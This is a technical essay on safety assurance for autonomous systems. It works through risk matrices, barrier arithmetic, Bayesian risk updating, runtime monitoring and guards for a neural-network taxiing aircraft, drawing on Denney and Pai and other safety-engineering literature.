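| Causes | Controller malfunction; obscured centerline markings |
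| Worst credible harm | Lateral runway overrun |
| Initial risk | 4A (medium) |
| Barriers | Runtime monitoring, controller failover, redundancy, perception failover, emergency braking |
| Residual risk | 4D (low) |
| Assumption to check | Markings are obscured in 5 percent of taxi runs in this context |

The digit in a risk level stands for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 5 (minimal). The letter stands for probability, from A (frequent) to E (extremely improbable).

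A hazard missing from the log gets no barriers and adds nothing to the calculated risk, so an incomplete log makes a system look safer than it is. The calculation can't show that hazards are missing, so the safety argument needs a separate claim that the search for hazards was thorough.

### Risk matrices and their critics

Levels such as 4A come from a *risk matrix*, a table with probability along one side and severity along the other. Engineers assign a level such as low, medium or high to every cell before they place any hazard in the table. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says the main attraction of a matrix is that managers quickly see the most significant risks without going through the minor ones.

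*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, a problem known as range compression, and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

The ranking error is easiest to see in a matrix with two rows and two columns. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 is high, and every hazard's frequency and severity add to 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.1 falls in a medium cell because only its frequency is high, but its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales falls in the low cell, and its risk is about 0.141. In this example every medium hazard carries less risk than every low one, so a manager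 who used the matrix to set priorities would do worse than one who chose at random.

The example depends on severe harms being rare and mild ones common, which is normal, partly because safety work makes severe harms rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested how much the problem matters in practice. They placed twelve infections that can be transmitted by blood transfusion in a risk matrix, using Canadian data on how common each was. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), which is the condition Cox's criticism depends on.

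For the real infections, the matrix put the larger risks in the higher category, but the low category contained risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. Vatanpour and colleagues found a ranking error only after they generated four more data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, counted as medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 counted as low. They concluded that the problem is real but limited, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. Twelve infections, with severity scores assigned by judgement, are weak evidence that the problem is limited.

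People also misread matrices. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total and found that a matrix was not always better than a paragraph of text. In a leaflet on this research, the Winton Centre at Cambridge reports that people using a standard matrix got only 7 of 18 risk comparisons right. When each category was five times as likely as the one before, labelling the categories 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped. The participants were members of the public, so the results provide little direct evidence about engineers. However, the centre also found that people favoured changes that moved a risk into a cell of another colour, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do so.

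*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods. That is good advice when engineers have usable probabilities, as they may for a barrier they have tested. When they don't, a matrix can still help them choose which hazards to examine first, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to operate the system.

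### How much risk is acceptable

One way to decide is to compare the calculated probability of harm with a target level of safety. Denney and Pai's illustrative target is one overrun per million taxi operations. They suppose that a tenth of operations take place in the dusk scenario, and convert the target into one overrun per 100,000 dusk operations. This conversion assigns the whole allowance to the dusk scenario and leaves none for other operations.

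Another gap in the example is that the approved design has a calculated overrun probability of 1.6 in 100,000, which is above even the converted target. Denney and Pai assume that the approved risk level meets the target and do not compare the two numbers. Their example therefore illustrates the method but does not show a system that meets its target.

A numerical target gives engineers no reason to reduce risk further once they have met it. The British and Australian civil aviation authorities use a different test, which requires risk to be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). Clothier, Denney and Pai describe a similar NASA test in *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*. Under that test, the risk must be tolerable, and it must be so low that any further improvement in safety would require an unacceptable sacrifice of money, performance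 or something else that matters.

Suppose a heated cover would keep fog off the taxiing aircraft's camera lens. If the only requirement were a numerical target, the engineers could leave the cover out if the aircraft already met it. Under ALARP, they would have to fit the cover or explain why the benefit did not justify the cost. Recording their reasoning is therefore part of the safety decision, because the authority needs to know which measures the engineers rejected and why. Clothier and colleagues add that meeting a numerical criterion may not be enough in law, and that operators must also show how they will keep meeting their safety objectives throughout the system's life.

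### The taxiing bow tie and its arithmetic

The bow tie diagram for the taxiing aircraft has the hazard in the middle, the causes on the left and the harm on the right. (Many guides call the middle event the "top event" and use "hazard" for the activity itself, such as taxiing.) Denney and Pai's published probabilities fit the following layout:

- Controller malfunction → runtime monitoring → controller failover → excessive offset
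- Obscured markings → redundancy → perception failover → excessive offset
- Excessive offset → emergency braking → runway overrun

Harm occurs along a path only if the cause occurs and every barrier fails. If the failures are independent, engineers can multiply the probabilities:

Pr(harm) = Pr(cause) × (1 − b₁) × (1 − b₂) × … × (1 − bₙ)

Each b is the integrity of one barrier. The example gives obscured markings a probability of 0.05 and perception failover an integrity of 0.75. The published results imply about 0.7 for redundancy and 0.996 for emergency braking. They also imply a probability of about 0.00025 that a controller malfunction gets past its barriers. Obscured markings then lead to an excessive offset with probability

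0.05 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.00375

Two paths lead to the same hazard. Adding their probabilities would count twice the cases in which both occur, so engineers subtract the overlap. This is the *inclusion–exclusion* rule:

Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B)

Here the overlap is less than one in a million, and the hazard has a probability of about 0.004. The correction matters for common events. Two independent paths with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 give a combined probability of 0.58, rather than the 0.7 from simple addition. With three paths, engineers add the three probabilities, subtract the overlap of each pair and add back the overlap of all three.

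An overrun also requires emergency braking to fail:

0.004 × 0.004 = 0.000016, or 1.6 in 100,000

The two paths to an overrun must be combined before the braking step because they share the same brakes. Treating them as independent introduces an error that is negligible here but can grow when a shared barrier is weak.

### When barriers fail together

Denney lists the assumptions behind this arithmetic: the causes are independent, the barriers fail independently, and a cause always produces the hazard if no barrier stops it. The last assumption is cautious, since an aircraft may stay on course even with faded markings. The independence assumptions are not cautious, and may be badly wrong for barriers that rely on the same sensors.

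Take two hypothetical barriers with integrities of 0.75 and 0.9. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.25 × 0.1 = 2.5 percent of demands, meaning the occasions that call for them to act. Now suppose that a camera fault defeats both in 2 percent of demands, and that they fail independently in the other 98 percent:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.025 = 0.0445

The combined failure rate is now 4.45 percent, nearly 80 percent higher. This assumes that 0.75 and 0.9 are the barriers' integrities when the camera is working. If those figures came from tests that already accounted for the camera fault, the combined rate would be about 3.9 percent. In either case, adding barriers that use the same camera cannot bring the rate below 2 percent.

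A shared fault raises the failure rate of a strong barrier by a larger factor than that of a weak one. If emergency braking used the same camera, a shared fault that disabled the braking in 1 percent of excessive offsets would raise its failure rate from 0.4 to about 1.4 percent, making overruns three and a half times as likely.

Testing each barrier separately does not show whether they could fail together, so the safety argument must address their independence. Clothier and colleagues give an example argument for two drone barriers, surveillance and avoidance manoeuvres, which covers the control of common causes of failure and the use of different implementations and data. For the taxiing aircraft, the engineers would need to say which barriers use the wing camera, which share a power supply or software, and what happens to each when that part fails. They would also need to check whether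 one barrier, working as intended, could hinder another.

### Updating the risk in service

Denney and Pai update the risk calculation with what happens in operation. They describe their uncertainty about the integrity of perception failover with a *Beta distribution*, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. Its two parameters act like counts of successes and failures, so the 24 successful and eight failed tests give Beta(24, 8), which has a mean of 24/32 = 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.075.

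After approval, the operator delays the failover to clear the runway sooner. In ten taxi operations, the failover then fails four times by its original requirement. Bayes' rule has a simple form here, because the new successes and failures are added to the old ones:

Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12)

The mean is now 30/42, or about 0.714. Denney and Pai also revise the probability of obscured markings. Their earlier data gave Beta(10, 190), with a mean of 0.05. They reason that the markings must have been obscured on the four occasions when the failover failed, which gives Beta(14, 196) and a mean of 0.067.

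With both changes, the probability of an overrun rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000. The *risk ratio*, the current probability divided by the approved one, is 2.39/1.60 = 1.49. The risk level in the matrix is still 4D, an example of range compression, so an operator who looked only at the matrix would miss the rise of almost half.

Next, the operator allows larger offsets from the centerline, so emergency braking starts later and its integrity falls from about 0.996 to 0.96. It now fails in one case in 25 instead of one in 250. The probability of an overrun rises to 2.4 in 10,000, about fifteen times the approved value, and Denney and Pai judge that it violates the target.

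Even at 2.4 overruns per 10,000 taxi runs, an operator has a 79 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs in these conditions without one. That record would seem to confirm that the changes were harmless, which is how practical drift goes unnoticed. Denney and Pai propose calculating the risk ratio repeatedly and fitting a line through the results, so that a rising slope gives warning before an accident happens.

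A ratio is also easier to trust than the absolute probability of a rare event. An error in estimating the integrity of redundancy, for example, affects the old and new risks almost equally, so it largely cancels out. But the ratio can rise for reasons other than practical drift. Paint can wear off a runway without anyone changing the aircraft or its procedures, and this needs a different remedy from drift.

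### Ten operations or ten demands

The calculation's counts are inconsistent if the failover acts only when markings are obscured. Six successes and four failures make ten demands on the failover, but the revised probability of obscured markings is based on only four occurrences.

Suppose first that all ten operations called for the failover. The markings were then obscured ten times, and their distribution should be Beta(20, 190), with a mean of 0.095. If only four operations called for it, the failover failed every time and had no new successes. Its distribution should be Beta(24, 12), with a mean of 0.667. Using the same values as before for the other barriers gives these results:

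| Reading | Failover integrity | Probability of obscured markings | Overruns per 100,000 operations | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published calculation | 0.714 | 0.067 | 2.39 | 1.49 |
| Ten demands | 0.714 | 0.095 | 3.37 | 2.10 |
| Four demands | 0.667 | 0.067 | 2.77 | 1.73 |

With emergency braking also relaxed, the two consistent readings give an overrun probability of 3.4 or 2.8 in 10,000, rather than the published 2.4. The general conclusion about drift still holds, but the published example understates the drift.

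The readings also support different conclusions about the barrier. A failover with a true integrity of 0.75 would fail at least four times in ten demands about 22 percent of the time, so that result could be chance. The same failover would fail four times in four demands only about 0.4 percent of the time. After four failures in four demands, an engineer should suspect that the altered failover doesn't work at all, although the updated mean is still 0.667.

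The mean stays high because the update combines the new results with 32 tests run before the operator changed the failover. Denney and Pai's formula treats the integrity as an unknown but fixed number. That is reasonable when only the amount of evidence has changed, but here the barrier has changed too. The old tests may still be informative, but someone has to argue why. Without that argument, the operator should give them less weight or test the altered barrier again.

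### Which reason has failed

Denney and Pai attach each safety indicator to an element of the risk model and to the matching claim in the safety argument. When a threshold is breached, engineers can therefore see which reason for believing the system safe is in doubt. For the taxiing aircraft, the links could look like this:

| What the operator counts | Claim or assumption | Where to look after a breach |
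|---|---|---|
| Failed disengagements per demand | Perception failover has an integrity of 0.75 | The failover, or the relevance of its tests |
| Runs with obscured markings | Markings are obscured in 5 percent of runs | Runway maintenance and weather |
| Failed emergency stops per excessive offset | Emergency braking has an integrity of 0.996 | The brakes and the moment they engage |
| Overruns per taxi operation | The risk of an overrun meets the target | All of the above, then causes missing from the model |

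The American standard UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators for autonomous products. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that, under the standard, a breach counts as showing that the linked claim is false. However, a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. The standard does not accept *lagging* indicators, such as accidents, on their own, and calls for *leading* ones that give earlier warning. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If an aircraft left the runway and no lower-level indicator had been breached, the set of indicators would have failed to give warning.

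Treating every breach as proof that a claim is false is too strict when there is little data. Denney and Pai allow two failures of perception failover in ten taxi operations. If every operation requires the failover, one with exactly the promised integrity of 0.75 would breach that threshold in 47 percent of ten-operation periods. If the failover is needed only when markings are obscured, and that happens in 5 percent of operations, the threshold is too lenient, because even a failover that never worked would breach it in only about 1 percent of periods.

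A useful threshold therefore needs the right unit and enough data. With 100 demands and a limit of 33 failures, a failover with an integrity of 0.75 would cause a false alarm about 3 percent of the time, and one whose integrity had fallen to 0.6 would go undetected about 9 percent of the time. But at a demand rate of 5 percent per operation, 100 demands would take at least 2,000 taxi runs in the same conditions. An operator who cannot wait that long has to accept more false alarms or watch for earlier signs, such as disengagements that were late but still met the requirement.

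### Accepting, repairing or stopping

The slides *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) give rules for responding to changes in risk figures. If causes and barriers perform as expected and the probability of harm has not risen, the data support the risk assessment and operation can continue. The design may even be more cautious than necessary.

If a cause has become more frequent or a barrier weaker, but the risk is still below the target, the operator can improve the barriers or accept the higher risk. If the risk exceeds the target, the design is probably unsafe, and the operator should generally stop, reassess the risk, and add barriers or redesign the system. Harm can also become more frequent while every known cause and barrier behaves as expected. The model is then probably missing something, and under the rules the design counts as incomplete, or as unsafe if the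 risk exceeds the target.

In the taxiing example, if the approved risk meets the target, as Denney and Pai assume, the rules call for either repairing the delayed disengagement or accepting the added risk. They call for stopping after the later change to emergency braking. The option to accept is the weak point in these rules, because practical drift can consist of several small increases in risk, each accepted separately. Comparing the risk after each increase with the originally approved risk, and recording why the increase was acceptable, would show the total increase.

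The slides also contain a rule for updating thresholds that could encourage drift. Suppose markings were obscured in 10 of 200 earlier runs, or 5 percent. The threshold for the next 100 runs is 5. If the operator counts 12, the new estimate is 22/300, or 7.3 percent, and the threshold for the following 100 runs rises to 7. The estimate is more realistic, but a bad period has made the alarm less sensitive. Engineers can avoid this by updating the estimate used to calculate risk while still basing the alarm on the approved value.

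A breach also has to affect the claims higher in the argument. Denney and colleagues colour claims green, orange or red and offer a strict and a permissive rule. The strict rule turns a parent claim red if any of its subclaims is red, while under the permissive rule a single green subclaim can prevent this. Suppose the failover no longer reliably detects bad estimates but still disengages quickly when it detects one. The parent claim needs both abilities, so only the strict rule correctly turns it red.

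### Joining design and operating evidence

Recent work tries to connect evidence from before approval with evidence from service, so that a change in either is reflected in the argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework with three phases. In the design phase, engineers check models of the system mathematically and build the first argument. In the runtime phase, monitors check assumptions and reopen a claim if an assumption fails or confidence drops below a set threshold. In the evolution phase, engineers work out which claims a software update or repeated alarm affects, and decide which evidence to produce again.

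The example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. It slows down at one radiation level and stops to await retrieval at a higher one. Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the design phase. Their software reruns the probability checks whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, and generates a new argument from the results. This prevents copying errors and stale results. Engineers must still manually add the labels that would connect claims to monitors.

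The generated argument has one claim for each property, so it records which checks passed but not why those checks are enough. It can also repeat a mistake made in translating a property into a formula. According to its description, one property is that critical radiation always triggers retrieval mode, but its formula, as printed, means that the robot will certainly be in retrieval mode during critical radiation at some point. A robot that ignored one critical reading and responded to the next could satisfy the formula while violating the description. A robot that never met critical radiation would satisfy the description but violate the formula. Automatically regenerating the argument would preserve such an error, so a person would still have to find it.

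*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) applies a related approach to a parking system that uses a neural network. It turns the safety argument into a formal model that software can use to compute confidence and link it to evidence from operation.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, focus on how fast confidence should fall after a failure. Their method divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* successes and *s* failures, the values are

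belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Successes in service gradually raise belief in the claim. Failures count against the claim in the usual way, but also move part of the remaining belief directly to disbelief. Herd and colleagues chose this extra penalty because they want a prompt reaction to danger more than an exact Bayesian estimate.

For perception failover, the 32 tests give a belief of 24/34, or 0.71. Adding six successes and four failures gives 30/44, or 0.68. If the penalty moves a share of belief equal to the disbelief from the new results alone (4/12), belief falls to 0.45. This gives a much stronger warning than the drop from 0.75 to 0.714 in Denney and Pai's approach. But 0.45 no longer estimates how often the failover works, so engineers should not use it as a barrier integrity in the path formula. Herd and colleagues regard the two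 approaches as complementary, which makes sense if the penalized figure is used as a warning and the Bayesian one is used in the risk model.

The penalty could also reduce belief in a barrier that performs as promised. Suppose a barrier has an accepted integrity of 0.9 and fails exactly once in every ten demands. Each group of ten demands would move a twelfth of the accumulated belief to disbelief. As the record grew, that loss would outweigh the gain from nine new successes, and belief would decline even though the barrier's performance had not changed. The method is better suited to claims for which any violation is a warning than to claims that allow a certain failure rate.

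Herd and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that detects traffic cones. Before deployment, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. During the simulation, a monitor counted a video frame as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones, and it updated the opinion after every ten frames. Belief fell quickly after violations and recovered slowly. The monitor could count missed cones only because the simulator supplied the true number. To count the network's errors on a real runway, an aircraft would need another source for its true position that keeps working when the camera fails.

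## Why learned behaviour strains both theories

Engineers developed safety arguments and risk models for parts they could specify and check, such as the taxiing aircraft's steering rule. Much of both still applies to the aircraft's neural network, but several of their assumptions do not.

### What carries over

An overrun does the same damage whether a neural network or a worn steering linkage caused it. Hazards and their severity depend on the aircraft and its surroundings, so the hazard log keeps its entry for an excessive offset, and the engineers must still give the authority their reasons. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, argue that established principles, such as searching for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems, but that engineers need additional methods. For example, they think engineers can realistically identify hazards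 in complex surroundings only scenario by scenario, and so must also argue that they have considered enough scenarios.

### Six assumptions

Conventional assurance starts from a complete specification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe three checks that follow from it. Engineers show that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything in the program that the requirements don't call for is harmless. Engineers can state that TaxiNet should use a picture to estimate the aircraft's offset from the centerline, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a centerline 1.2 metres to the left. The training pictures stand in for the missing specification, and they can have gaps that would be obvious in a written one. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis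 and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, examined a training set in which the aircraft always rolled down the runway normally and safely. The set had no examples of an aircraft entering halfway along. Engineers therefore need evidence that the data cover the operational design domain.

Traceability means that an engineer can follow each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. None of the network's two million parameters belongs to a particular requirement, so engineers cannot pick out the parts that no requirement calls for and check that they are harmless. They can still trace a requirement to data, such as "works at dusk" to a set of dusk pictures and the network's test results on them. Those results show how the network performed on the pictures, but not what it learned from them.

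The third assumption is that someone understands the internal design. An engineer who knows that the same few lines of code handle offsets of 1.0 and 1.1 metres can test one and draw conclusions about the other. With a network this inference is weak, because a change to an image too small for a person to notice can alter the output abruptly. Bloomfield and Rushby report that methods for ruling this out had scaled only to fairly simple systems by 2025. Even if it were ruled out, the network could still give similar but wrong outputs for similar inputs.

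Failure modes are harder to anticipate too. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, list the usual prompts for analysing software failures: an output can be missing, unrequested, early, late or wrong in value. These prompts still work for a network, but most of the problems are wrong values. If the aircraft is 3 metres from the centerline and the network estimates 0.5 metres, the estimate is wrong but plausible, so a check for impossible values would accept it. Fenn and colleagues knew of no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* instead treats the network as a sensor and estimates a probability distribution for its error, which the risk model can use.

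Risk models also multiply failure probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Two perception systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would both fail on the same demand once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this argument simplistic. Some scenes are hard to interpret, so even networks with different designs and training data may fail on the same ones. Testing can give engineers modest confidence in independence, but not enough to support a figure like one in 100 million.

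The last assumption is that the environment is stable. A network can perform worse even though nobody has changed it, for example because the sun is lower or the airport has used a different paint. Engineers call this *dataset shift*, meaning that the inputs in service no longer resemble the training data. Finding and fixing difficult cases may also not exhaust them, because Bloomfield and Rushby point to evidence that rare cases do not become scarcer as engineers collect more of them.

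### How far testing alone can go

If engineers cannot reason from the design, they might simply test the whole aircraft. Suppose each taxi run has the same unknown probability *p* of an overrun, and the runs are independent. The probability of *n* runs without an overrun is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To show at 95 percent confidence that the overrun probability is below *p*, the engineers need enough clean runs that such a record would have had at most a 5 percent chance if the true probability were *p* or higher:

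(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. For Denney and Pai's illustrative target of one overrun per million taxi operations, the engineers need about three million runs without an overrun. A single overrun would raise the required number of runs to about 4.7 million.

A test aircraft that made 50 runs a day would take 164 years to complete three million. He and Schumann report that one simulated taxi run takes about three minutes, so three million would take 17 years on one simulator but about two months on a hundred. The number of runs is then feasible, and the difficulty is to ensure that they are independent and that the simulator matches the runway. The engineers must draw the test conditions at random, in the proportions that occur in service, and they must recognize every failure.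 They also have to argue that the future will resemble the past, which becomes harder if they retrain the network halfway through.

Denney and Pai's risk model needs far fewer tests because it splits the overrun into parts that can be tested separately. Confirming its overrun probability of 1.6 in 100,000 directly would take nearly 190,000 runs without an overrun, whereas confirming that emergency braking fails in less than 0.4 percent of demands takes about 750 successful stops. But this reduction depends on the barriers failing independently.

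### What prior knowledge can add

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, and *conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to combine what they already believe with test results. Let θ be their confidence, before testing, that the system has no fault that could cause the failure in question. If it does have such a fault, let *q* be the probability of failure in each run. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the next *m* will also be clean is

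[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Nobody knows *q*. The method is conservative because it uses whichever value of *q* gives the lowest result. That value is neither very large nor very small, because the tests would probably have exposed a fault with a very large *q*, and a fault with a very small *q* would rarely show itself in service.

With θ = 0.95, the formula guarantees at least a 96.4 percent chance that *n* clean runs will be followed by another 10*n*. This is the basis for the tenfold extension that Bloomfield and Rushby use. But an engineer with that prior confidence would have expected at least a 95 percent chance of no failures before any tests, so nearly all of the guarantee comes from the prior. With θ = 0.5 the guarantee falls to about 60 percent, and with θ = 0 there is no guarantee.

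For conventional software, θ comes from design reviews, proofs and analysis of the code. The network has no such source. Even in the best of the simulated conditions described earlier, its estimates failed to reveal 5 percent of the violations. Its developers therefore know that it makes errors that matter, so their θ for the network alone is zero. They could start from the weaker belief that its failure rate is below some small number, but they wanted to establish that by testing.

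Prior confidence also lets an operator extend the claim in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call *bootstrapping*. An operator might use 1,000 clean test runs to support 10,000 runs in the first year and, if those are also clean, use all 11,000 to support 110,000 more. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, but accepts it when justified prior confidence comes first. He also points out that the earliest users bear the greatest risk. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that this is acceptable if the initial risk is already tolerable and experience then lowers the estimated risk. However, a developer who improves a learned component every year interrupts the record on which the next stage depends.

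### Guarding the network

The prior confidence can come from a different part of the aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a *dependability perspective*, in which engineers place as little trust as possible in the learned part and surround it with simpler systems that they understand well enough to assure. They contrast this with a *trustworthiness perspective*, in which engineers seek assurance for the learned part itself through careful training and testing. They regard the two as ends of a spectrum.

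Adding a guard can make a low overrun rate easier to demonstrate. If the network lets the aircraft exceed its offset in fewer than one run in 100, and the guard fails to stop the aircraft in fewer than one in 10,000 of those cases, the overrun rate is below one in a million. About 300 clean runs would support the network's figure. Supporting the guard's figure would take 30,000 successful interventions, or fewer if the engineers have good reason to think the guard has no faults. But the guard's failure rate must hold in the situations where the network has already failed, and those may be difficult for the guard too.

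How much protection the guard gives then depends on what it has to perceive. Bloomfield and Rushby's favourable example is a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the drone, so the guard needs no learned component. Their unfavourable example is a self-driving car whose guard checks each planned manoeuvre against a learned system's picture of the surroundings. If that picture omits a pedestrian, even a flawless check can approve a manoeuvre that hits them.

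The taxiing aircraft is more like the drone, at least for this hazard. A runway doesn't move, so a guard could compare a satellite position with a surveyed map of the centerline. It would have to measure the offset to well within 2 metres and react before the aircraft reached the edge. A truck on the runway wouldn't be on the map, so the guard would have to detect it to prevent a collision.

This leaves open why a guard that can measure the offset so well doesn't steer the aircraft itself. One possible reason is that the satellite position is good enough to detect a departure from the line but too coarse to follow it smoothly. Another is that the signal often drops out, but then the guard would have to stop the aircraft each time, and the operator would gain little from the camera.

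Crude guards also intervene too often. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a remedy from nuclear power stations, where a limitation system between the normal controls and the emergency shutdown corrects most problems before a shutdown is necessary. A second network with its own camera could similarly slow the aircraft when the two networks' estimates disagree, and leave hard braking to the conventional guard. Engineers would need only modest confidence in the second network, because its job is to make hard stops rare. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several conventional guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, with a detector that selects the right one. The detector would also need assurance, although they expect its task to be fairly simple.

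Fenn and colleagues assessed guards of this kind against aviation practice and were less optimistic. Aviation gives each function a *development assurance level*, from A for the most critical to E. Under current practice, a complex function may have level C if a monitor and a backup at level A protect it. For a learned function, that arrangement requires that the function itself reach at least level C, that the monitor detect all of the function's failures in all operating conditions, and that none of those failures disable the monitor. They think that separating the function from the monitor could satisfy the last condition, but find it unclear whether anyone can satisfy the first two.

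Detection is the weak point, because many monitors that look for unfamiliar images are themselves learned. A monitor could instead use a separate sensor to check for conditions that degrade the network, such as low light, but engineers have to know what those conditions are. The network that Asaadi and colleagues tested on a clear day at 11:45 had trained on clear mornings but still missed four out of five violations. A monitor that checked only for a clear morning would not have stopped it.

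A method from the car industry shows how a sound proof can fail to address the whole hazard. Software enlarges the box that a network draws around each detected object, by an amount proven to make the box cover the whole object. The proof holds only if the original box at least partly overlaps the object. When the network misses an object completely, there is no box to enlarge, and Fenn and colleagues note that other measures must deal with that case.

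NASA's recommendations fall between these positions. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) recommend that the protection be simpler than the function it protects and keep working in conditions that make that function fail. They cite successful precedents, including a system on military aircraft that takes control when the pilot does not respond to a warning of imminent ground impact. But they say that such protection does not remove the duty to assure the protected function. The arithmetic above supports this, because the same guard would allow ten times as many overruns if the network strayed in one run out of ten instead of one in 100.

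### Arguing about the remaining uncertainty

Where no conventional guard can detect the hazard, engineers have to make claims about the learned component itself. McDermid and colleagues keep the existing safety process and add analyses to it. They divide an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. One analysis looks for errors in the system's understanding of its surroundings, such as estimating that an aircraft is 0.5 metres off course when it is 3 metres off. Another looks for decisions that would be undesirable even if that understanding were perfect, such as steering so sharply on a wet runway that the aircraft skids, which a better network would not prevent.

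Their process also requires an argument about what happens outside the intended conditions, when handing control to a person may be impracticable. For example, if fog arrives when an aircraft is halfway down the runway, the aircraft is still moving but no longer in the conditions it was designed for. A companion method, AMLAS, covers the learned component. McDermid and colleagues admit that their approach does not specify precisely how much evidence is enough. Two teams could follow every step and present the authority with very different amounts of testing, and the process would not determine which had done enough.

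In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse what causes uncertainty in safety arguments for AI-based autonomous systems. They look for extensions that would bring assurance closer to the level of conventional safety-critical systems, but claim only that a combination of extensions "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

The taxiing aircraft shows why the cause of a doubt matters. Suppose the claim is that the network's estimates are within half a metre of the truth at dusk. Engineers may doubt that half a metre is accurate enough for the controller. They may also doubt that the test pictures resemble the real runway, or that high overall accuracy is good evidence of accuracy on the rare pictures that lead to overruns. More test pictures of the same kind would make the measured accuracy look more certain but would resolve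 none of these doubts. To resolve them, engineers would need tests of the whole aircraft for the first, pictures from the runway itself for the second, and a deliberate search for bad cases for the third.

Such an explicit account helps an authority choose restrictions, such as daylight only. But it isn't enough to determine how much doubt the authority should accept, and even a long, honest list of doubts can't replace a low failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is stronger on this point wherever a conventional guard is possible. Burton and colleagues' approach matters most for what a guard can't cover, including the guard's own assumptions.

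Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive monitoring requirements from such doubts. For each element of the safety argument, they ask what could happen in service to defeat it. They then define what to monitor, how to judge it and what triggers a response. In their self-driving vehicle example, one claim is that the test vehicle represents the vehicles in service. A later change to those vehicles would undermine that claim, so the operator must monitor the change reports. On the taxiing aircraft, a mechanic might fit a camera with a slightly different lens. No sensor would raise an alarm, but the maintenance record would show the change.

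The method finds only challenges that someone can foresee. It can also require information that is hard to get. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose counting the objects that a fleet of vehicles fails to detect, but a vehicle can't record an object it didn't detect, so someone has to find these errors by other means.

### Estimating the risk during a taxi run

A monitor could estimate how likely an error is at each moment. In 2020, Denney and colleagues proposed a system architecture for this and introduced the *dynamic assurance case*, a safety case in which some elements respond to data from operation. Its central element is an *assurance measure*, the calculated probability that a property holds. For the taxiing aircraft, the property is that the true offset is less than 2 metres.

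Asaadi and colleagues calculated it with a *dynamic Bayesian network*, a probability model that repeats the same set of variables at successive moments. The model divides the width of the runway into nine bands, seven inside the limit and one beyond it on each side. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A set of 280 decision trees, trained on runway pictures with known positions, assigns a probability to each band from the current camera picture.
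2. A detector checks whether the picture is unlike the training data. If it is, the model no longer treats the picture as a good guide to the aircraft's position.
3. The model takes account of the aircraft's probable position at the previous step and of the network's estimates at that time, because the controller steered by them.
4. It adds up the probabilities of the two outer bands.
5. It repeats the calculation without new pictures for steps of a third of a second, to forecast about two seconds ahead. The designers based this period on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the limit.

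If the two outer bands have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.22, for example, the aircraft has a 32 percent chance of being over the limit. This exceeds the 30 percent threshold, so the claim of safe taxiing no longer holds. The system combines the result with a simple model of how likely an overrun is in the current state, then commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop.

In the simulator, the measure detected far more violations than the network's own estimates did. Detection rose from 1 to 99 percent under the overcast sky at 12:15, and from 20 to 80 percent on the clear day at 11:45. For another network, trained on afternoon pictures, the measure had a perfect score in all three test conditions. A perfect score is strong evidence only if the sample is large. By the rule of three used above, detecting all of 30 violations is still compatible with missing one in ten.

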